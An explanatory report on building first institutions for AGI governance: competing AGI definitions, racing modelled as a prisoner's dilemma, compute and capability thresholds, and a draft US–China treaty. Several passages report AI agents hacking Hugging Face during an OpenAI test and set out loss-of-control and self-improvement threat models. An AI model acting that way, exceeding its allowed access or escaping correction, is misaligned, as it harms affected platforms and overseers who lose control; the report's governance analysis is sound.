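# First Institutions for Governing Artificial General Intelligence: Agreements, Oversight Bodies and Checks on Power

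## AGI and the case for building institutions early

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed agreements, oversight bodies and minimum legal duties to govern it, and many of them want the first of these measures in place before AGI exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had already arrived, although there was no agreed way to check his claim.

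### What the words mean

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces one early definition of AGI to work on international security in 1997. It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system's cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and speed. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

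The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model with full marks in nine domains but still zero for memory storage would score 90% and fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, though it might well outperform people at most paid work and so meet OpenAI's definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a lower bar, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay, defines full AGI as a system that can do, without help, every cognitive task that even the most capable people can do.

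*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to have a fixed reference point. The theoretical point seems right. A law can still work with a theoretically imperfect definition if a developer and a regulator would draw the line in the same place, but at present they might not.

Part of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and ability as a single scale. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates them: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do.

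Huang's announcement followed a similar remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

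Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. This term is also relative, and this year's frontier model will soon be ordinary, but people can at least point to a current example at any time.

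The US government now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", which is easy to confuse with the narrower term "superintelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, including a program that recommends films. The order doesn't change the scope of existing law, but Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In December, Giella (2026),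 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on agency websites. Senator Bernie Sanders was using the older, narrower meaning when he called that week for a ban on superintelligence.

### Four problems

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The most alarming version involves self-improvement, in which an AI system does AI research and helps build a better successor, which does the research even faster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the argument that machines able to improve themselves and pursue their own goals would probably cause human extinction. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of fully unconstrained self-improvement, according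 to Giella. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption because frictions usually slow such growth long before it runs away.

Actual events have been smaller. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, during a test that OpenAI was running. Aguirre (2026) treats this as proof that companies have already lost control of their products in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for tighter controls. But experts whom Reuters interviewed about this kind of incident saw no sign of machines developing a will of their own, according to a summary by Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, worried that autonomous systems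 would exploit weaknesses to reach their assigned goals by unexpected routes. Even this more mundane concern is reason enough to want someone outside the company watching the test.

In cases of misuse, the system follows its instructions, but the person giving them intends harm. The same skill is often useful for both attack and defence. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could let someone with limited access to a machine gain much more control over it. That list would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. High running costs offer some protection for now, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 or less in six years.

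AGI could help a few people concentrate power, even without an accident or a crime. Rulers and companies have always depended on large numbers of officials, engineers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse. An AI system can be copied exactly, including its memories, and nobody has to persuade the copies. Whoever controls enough of them could do without much of that human cooperation. This argument is about what AGI would make possible, and there is little direct evidence for it. The risk also complicates the other problems, because people seeking power would have reason to capture any body strong enough to halt every developer in the world.

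Racing, the fourth problem, makes the other three worse because developers or states skimp on safety when a rival might reach AGI first. In the US, racing is close to official policy. The January 2025 order in the Federal Register (2025) commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the November order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* opens by describing America as being in a race. Yet Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Simple game theory shows how a company can race towards AGI and still sincerely want everyone to slow down.

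### Why developers race when both would rather not

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. Pacing means holding back until safeguards catch up. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does one point better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pacing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

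A promise to pace doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so each developer still gains by breaking it. An enforceable agreement changes the payoffs by penalizing developers that race. Suppose inspectors catch a developer that races with probability q, and it then faces a penalty p. The expected penalty is qp, and once this is greater than 1, pacing is the better choice whatever the other side does. If detection is certain, any penalty above 1 is enough. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty must be, and below some level of detection no penalty that governments would really impose is large enough.

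Repeated interaction can sometimes replace the enforcer. Suppose the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and once one has raced, the other will race in every later round. Cheating then gains a developer one point now and loses it one point in every later round, so it is no better off cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Trade disputes often look like this. A race to AGI may not, because a developer that expects the first winner to take a permanent lead sees no later rounds in which it could be punished.

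The 4 is the least certain number in the table because it assumes that racing alone is the best outcome for the racer. A developer convinced that racing would end in loss of control, even for the winner, might put a 2 there. Pacing would then be the best reply to a rival that paces, though racing would remain the best reply to a rival that races. In that game, the two sides need proof of each other's conduct more than they need punishment. Much therefore depends on what the people in charge privately believe about the risk. More players make either game harder, since one capable developer outside the agreement can restore the temptation to race for everyone inside it.

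### Agreements, oversight bodies and baseline rules

Proposals for initial institutions, on which later ones would build, combine agreements, oversight bodies and baseline rules. An agreement lets rivals under different governments commit to pacing together. It can apply across borders, which a national law mostly cannot, but it binds only those who join. An oversight body is an organisation with authority to assess, inspect or restrict AI development. It can look inside a company and handle cases that the drafters of a text did not foresee. In the game, it raises q. A baseline rule is a minimum legal duty that every covered developer must meet, whether or not it has joined an agreement. A court can attach a penalty to the rule, which supplies p.

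Agreements, inspectors and national rules are each weak alone. Without inspectors, the parties to an agreement have to trust each other to comply. Inspectors without a rule behind them can find a violation but can't act on it. A rule in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to race, although those who want access to a large market have some reason to follow its rules. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements, so domestic rules would also put pressure on foreign firms.

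Some agreements are multi-stakeholder, meaning that companies or civil-society groups are parties alongside governments. One model is the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018. This approach is attractive for AI because companies hold the models and most of the expertise, but it could also let them write the terms.

Instruments also differ in legal force. Binding ones, such as treaties and statutes, create legal duties. Non-binding ones are public statements of intent, such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which heads of state issued jointly in September 2026, and the accord that technology executives signed at the White House the same month. Binding instruments are not always enforceable. A treaty without inspectors or penalties creates legal duties but barely changes the sums in the table. A voluntary promise can hold for years if a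 company would lose customers or staff by breaking it.

Checks and balances let separate holders of power review, limit or block one another. The renaming of AI is a low-stakes example. Trump could change the term in executive documents, but only Congress can change it in statute, and Representative Ted Lieu has promised that Congress will not. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Applied to AGI, the same principle would let a regulator stop a company's training run, a court overrule the regulator, and a legislature rewrite the powers of both.

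### Why start before AGI arrives

Disagreement over how to define AGI is a reason to start building institutions early. No test will establish when AGI has arrived, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. A government that waits for agreement that AGI exists may not act until well after the problems have begun.

The speed of AI progress is another reason to build institutions early. The same report estimates that effective compute, the computing power available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly hardware gains of 1.5, investment growth of 2.5 and algorithmic gains of 3, and rounds the result down from a little over 11. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years, which is less time than the European Union's AI Act took to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry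 into force in August 2024. Bargaining may also get harder with time, because every developer has to fear the 1 in the table while nobody knows who will win the race, but a clear leader no longer has to.

The US government disagrees, at least about international bodies. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, as Wiley Rein reports. Early rules could also adopt the wrong definition, or burden a technology that spreads no faster than the internet did, a possibility Genewein and colleagues leave open. These objections are strongest against early bans and licences, which would be expensive mistakes if progress stalled. They are much weaker against an early capacity to test models and learn of accidents, which would cost far less and be useful whether or not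 progress stalled.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
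- 23 January 2025: President Trump signs the order that makes global AI dominance US policy.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the US and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
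- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on frontier AI.
- 24 November 2025: Trump signs the order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
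- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 21 September 2026: Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopt a declaration that AI must stay under human control.
- 22 September 2026: UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI; Trump rejects any international scheme to govern it.
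- 23 September 2026: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face brief the UN Security Council.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order, and technology executives sign a separate accord, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- 30 September 2026: California's governor orders state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence".
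- 30 November 2026: The Next Web reports that OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence.
- Early December 2026: Senator Sanders declares AI a national emergency and calls for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

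## Deciding which AI systems and activities the rules cover

Every duty needs a trigger, which is a fact that decides whether the duty applies. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, drafters have looked for triggers that are easier to establish: how much computing went into a model, how it performs in tests, how big its developer is, what people use it for, and what kind of research is under way. Each of these covers some harmless activity and misses some dangerous activity. Laws on frontier models rely mostly on the amount of computing, often together with company size.

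### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the rated speed of NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip. Together they do 4×10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

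Either project would need a lot of chips and electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can restrict access to advanced chips and can use FLOP as a quantity in their rules. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all contain a compute threshold, a level at which duties begin. So does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

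| Instrument | Threshold | What lies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models that count as a systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Frontier models |
| SB 53 | $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, which have extra duties |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Frontier models |
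| RAISE Act | $500 million in yearly revenue (the version passed in June 2025 used $100 million in computing costs) | Large developers |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Banned training runs |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP | Banned further training of existing models |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Training runs that need approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Chip clusters that must sit in monitored facilities |

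The draft treaty's limits on cluster size and training compute reinforce each other. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so a secret run on a permitted cluster would be very slow. The draft also has a counting rule to stop developers from lowering their compute totals by switching to a different number format.

The treaty's strict limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, is below the thresholds in all three laws, but the treaty would ban a new run of that size. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set them low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

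That second reason matters a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two. The company with 10,000 chips could train it in 48 days next year and in eight days the year after. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months and below the treaty's strict limit after just over two and a half years.

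The sixfold figure may be too high for this purpose. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which would lengthen those two and a half years to more than four. Some techniques also help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. The gains that companies measure on their largest runs may therefore be smaller for someone trying to stay below a threshold.

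Still, some frontier models already fall below the American thresholds. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, however capable they are. The figure already includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, so counting those stages would not put the models over the threshold. In the same post, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. That seems right for agreements with high, fixed thresholds, but less clearly so for the draft treaty, which sets far lower limits and also restricts research. Kaplan said only "most", so the largest Claude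 models may still be above 10^26 FLOP.

People who want to revise thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Ansari reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, and points out that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Miotti (2023), who drafts a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, expects thresholds to come down as algorithms improve. Both can be right, because thresholds serve different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the few leading developers has to rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. A legislature has to choose between these aims before it can tell which revision is an improvement.

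Regulators also depend on developers' own figures. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. A developer could split training across reporting boundaries, or use distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs with less computing. New York's legislature tried to cover distillation in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

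### Tested capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use compute limits instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, so it can't be run until there is a model to test. Evaluations can therefore support a rule about release, but they come too late for a rule about whether to start training.

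Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators can all run such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. The results depend heavily on the setup. A rule covering models that score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra when tested with the adapter, but not with the standard setup. Developers who expect a high score to bring new duties also have little reason to look for the setup that produces one. Tests can also overstate a model's danger, since a model can do very well on exam questions without being much use to an attacker.

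Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using a measure closer to the training process, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with equal loss could differ a lot in what they can do.

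The EU considers both training compute and capability. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. This is probably better than relying on either measure alone, because regulators can first sort models by compute, which is easy to measure, and then use tests to correct errors. However, the regulator needs staff who can judge the evidence.

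### Size of the developer

Lowering a compute threshold to catch efficient models also brings in smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on these grounds to a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. He said the bill would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

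Sacks has a point about cost. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip runs at the speed assumed above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But Sacks also puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures for most of this year's Claude models.

A test of company size can protect start-ups without raising the compute threshold. Revenue is easy to measure, and auditors and tax authorities already check it. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the rules by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, and neither does a secret government project. Spending is a better guide to what a developer can build, though it is harder for outsiders to see.

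SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Combining spending with compute largely answers Sacks's objection, but the bill would not cover a small team that makes an existing model more dangerous at little expense.

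### Type of use, and the case for resilience

The AI Act also regulates by use, placing extra duties on AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider declares what a system is for, the organisation using it knows what it actually does, and the regulator for that sector can check. Regulating by use leaves most harmless uses alone, although it can burden a simple program that ranks job applicants. It works less well for general-purpose models, which have too many uses to list. It also can't deal with an AI system that escapes control before anyone has put it to use.

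In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should make society more resilient to harmful uses of AI rather than restrict models. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think a model can't reliably prevent misuse because it lacks context. A marketer and a fraudster can send the same persuasive email, and only someone who sees the link or the recipient can tell which is which. They conclude that the best defences are outside the model, such as email filters and secure software. They also argue that limiting who may build models would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their failures.

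Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. But only a few months had passed since the launch, and the rate of incidents among ordinary adults would reveal little about attacks on targets such as power grids.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence exists. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers may get the new ability first. For example, it may become possible to secure all critical computer systems, but models could learn to attack them before anyone has finished securing them. This reply is good for rare, catastrophic misuse but much weaker for fraud and spam, where society can survive many failures while it adapts.

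The deeper disagreement is over whether humans would lose control of capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen in the way Scher and colleagues fear, so they see little need to stop anyone from building it. Evidence on that question would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about email filters. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor do support transparency and incident reporting, and those duties also need a rule for when they apply.

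### Kind of research

Compute limits leave developers free to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They therefore want to restrict large training runs and also research that advances towards superintelligence, the most worrying kind being research in which AI improves AI.

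Outsiders can see little of what kind of research a company is doing, so measurement has to start inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

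Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to account for compute in which a company logs every job that runs on its chips, along with the chip-hours used, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. In their example, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then.

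Classifying the jobs is harder than counting the hours they use. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may both count as safety work and improve a product. A broad definition of restricted research would cover much of the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for, but companies will relabel their work to get around a narrow one. Some of the most valuable ideas may also need very little compute, so they would barely show up in the log. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also interview researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

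SB 27 would leave most of the research legal. It would cap the share of compute that a covered company could devote to frontier research and development, and would make the company wait before using a new model to automate that work.

### Banning AGI by its outcome

A ban on AGI itself would be hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as AGI. Miotti's draft treaty contains such a ban, alongside a ban on systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. It defines AGI as AI that achieves "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". If Blaise Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI arrived years ago, the signatories would have to shut down today's chatbots. Under the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the ban would not have covered GPT-5. A court would have to choose between these readings, and a company could not know in advance which one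 it would pick.

A developer breaks a ban on an outcome only by producing that outcome, when it is too late for the ban to prevent it. This is a worse problem than vagueness. There may also be no safe way to find out whether a developer has built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test directly.

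Defining the ban by developers' intent doesn't solve the problem either. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and an inspector can often tell a weapon's intended purpose by examining it. Scher and colleagues point out that such wording would not stop someone from creating a banned system by accident. For example, a developer might train a model to write software and end up with something much more general.

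Their solution is a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. In practice, the ban therefore still depends on compute and research limits. The outcome clause still has some use, because it would apply to a dangerous system built by an unforeseen method with very little compute. Miotti pairs the clause with a review of the ban threshold at least once a year, so that the threshold can be adjusted to keep serving the ban's purpose.

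### Open-weight models and models that stay inside a company

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Once the weights are public, no regulator can recall them, and the people who alter the model may be unknown. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had already released the weights of many of these models, so the draft treaty doesn't try to stop people from using them. The treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to prevent large modifications but would still allow small ones, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less compute than the limit.

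Publishing a model's weights also makes restrictions on other models less durable. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, keeping a new closed model from the public gives defenders about half a year to prepare. That is useful to those who favour resilience, but it is a short time to secure a hospital or a water company. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

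Rules that take effect at release or sale don't cover a model that its developer keeps in-house. The AI Act mostly applies once a provider puts a model on the European market. Its recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Yet AI would first speed up AI research inside a company's own laboratory. The draft treaty's limits apply to training, whether or not the developer releases the model.

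SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't cover everything a covered model does. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the hack of Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, says this gap was a mistake.

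## Choosing an agreement between governments

California cannot regulate a laboratory in Beijing, and the EU's rules mostly apply to foreign developers only once they sell in Europe. To cover developers outside the reach of such rules, governments need an agreement with one another. They could begin with the US and China, a coalition of willing countries, or every member of the UN. They also have to choose how much to commit to in writing. A short declaration commits them to the least and a detailed treaty to the most, while a framework convention starts with general duties and leaves the specifics to later protocols.

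### Who joins first

The US and China are the obvious founders of an agreement because most frontier AI comes from them. Two governments can bargain faster than the UN's 193 members, and each can offer the other what it most wants, which is for its rival to hold back. But they have little trust in each other, and there is no agreement if either refuses. Other countries would also have to live with rules that the two powers wrote for themselves.

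A coalition of willing countries can start before others agree to take part. Its members already share a view of the danger, so they can quickly set up common tests or a shared register of accidents, and other countries can join later. But the most willing countries may have the least AI development to restrain. Iceland, for example, would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence. A coalition has leverage only if its members control something that developers need, such as a large market or a step in making chips. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

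Talks among all UN members give a say to the many countries that will live with the effects of AI without building any, and governments accept limits more readily when they helped to write them. But these talks usually aim for consensus, so a determined government can stall them, and a text that every government will accept tends to contain only weak commitments.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined two of these routes. The US and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty now has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues note that it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has so far survived those exceptions, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it would not survive a single country building it outside an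 agreement.

### How much to put on paper

A declaration takes weeks rather than years, needs no vote in parliament, and can attract governments that would never sign a treaty. The US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The US and Britain broke no promise when they declined to sign the Paris declaration fifteen months later.

A framework convention commits its parties to broad aims and regular meetings, and they negotiate specific limits later, in protocols. The best precedent is the agreement to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on chemicals, but governments added them two and a half years later in the Montreal Protocol. The climate convention of 1992 is a discouraging precedent. Its first protocol with binding targets, agreed in Kyoto, did not take effect until 2005, and the US never ratified it. If effective compute grows tenfold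 a year, it would grow about 300-fold even in the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

A detailed treaty sets out limits, inspections and procedures in advance, so each side knows what counts as cheating, which rivals need more than friends do. But the first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and AI would outgrow most numerical limits in that time. A detailed treaty on AI therefore has to give someone the power to change its limits, and states will argue over who that should be.

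### A detailed treaty led by the US and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty makes the US and China the first two members of an Executive Council, which can admit others. They expect nearly all other countries to join the treaty, drawn by access to chips and, if necessary, pressured by sanctions. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues would therefore copy a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

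Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It also promises to help, or at least not to obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty from developing or deploying it.

To support the promise, each party must gather its larger chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. Training runs large enough to need approval can start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have both agreed in writing, and the runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or make training much cheaper or easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted, and people can keep using existing models. Parties may not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty without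 special permission.

A Coalition Technical Body runs this system day to day. It tracks chips, keeps the list of approved techniques and proposes changes to the rules. Its Director-General can change a compute threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and it sets the budget. It decides only by consensus, and any member can veto what the technical body does. The Council can amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, who may only make suggestions.

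This arrangement reflects who holds power, and the US and China would be unlikely to accept much less control. But an inspection of a suspected secret site also needs consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body learns. That might satisfy the US and China, but it would do little to reassure countries with far less intelligence capacity, such as Kenya.

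If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the draft allows any party to sabotage or bomb facilities where a state is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. A party may leave with a year's notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters first.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their plan. Neither government has the political will for it. It would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. An authoritarian government could abuse the powers to monitor researchers, though they think this danger is smaller than leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. A few researchers with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI might escape notice. And because the chips would not be destroyed, a country that broke the treaty could move quickly.

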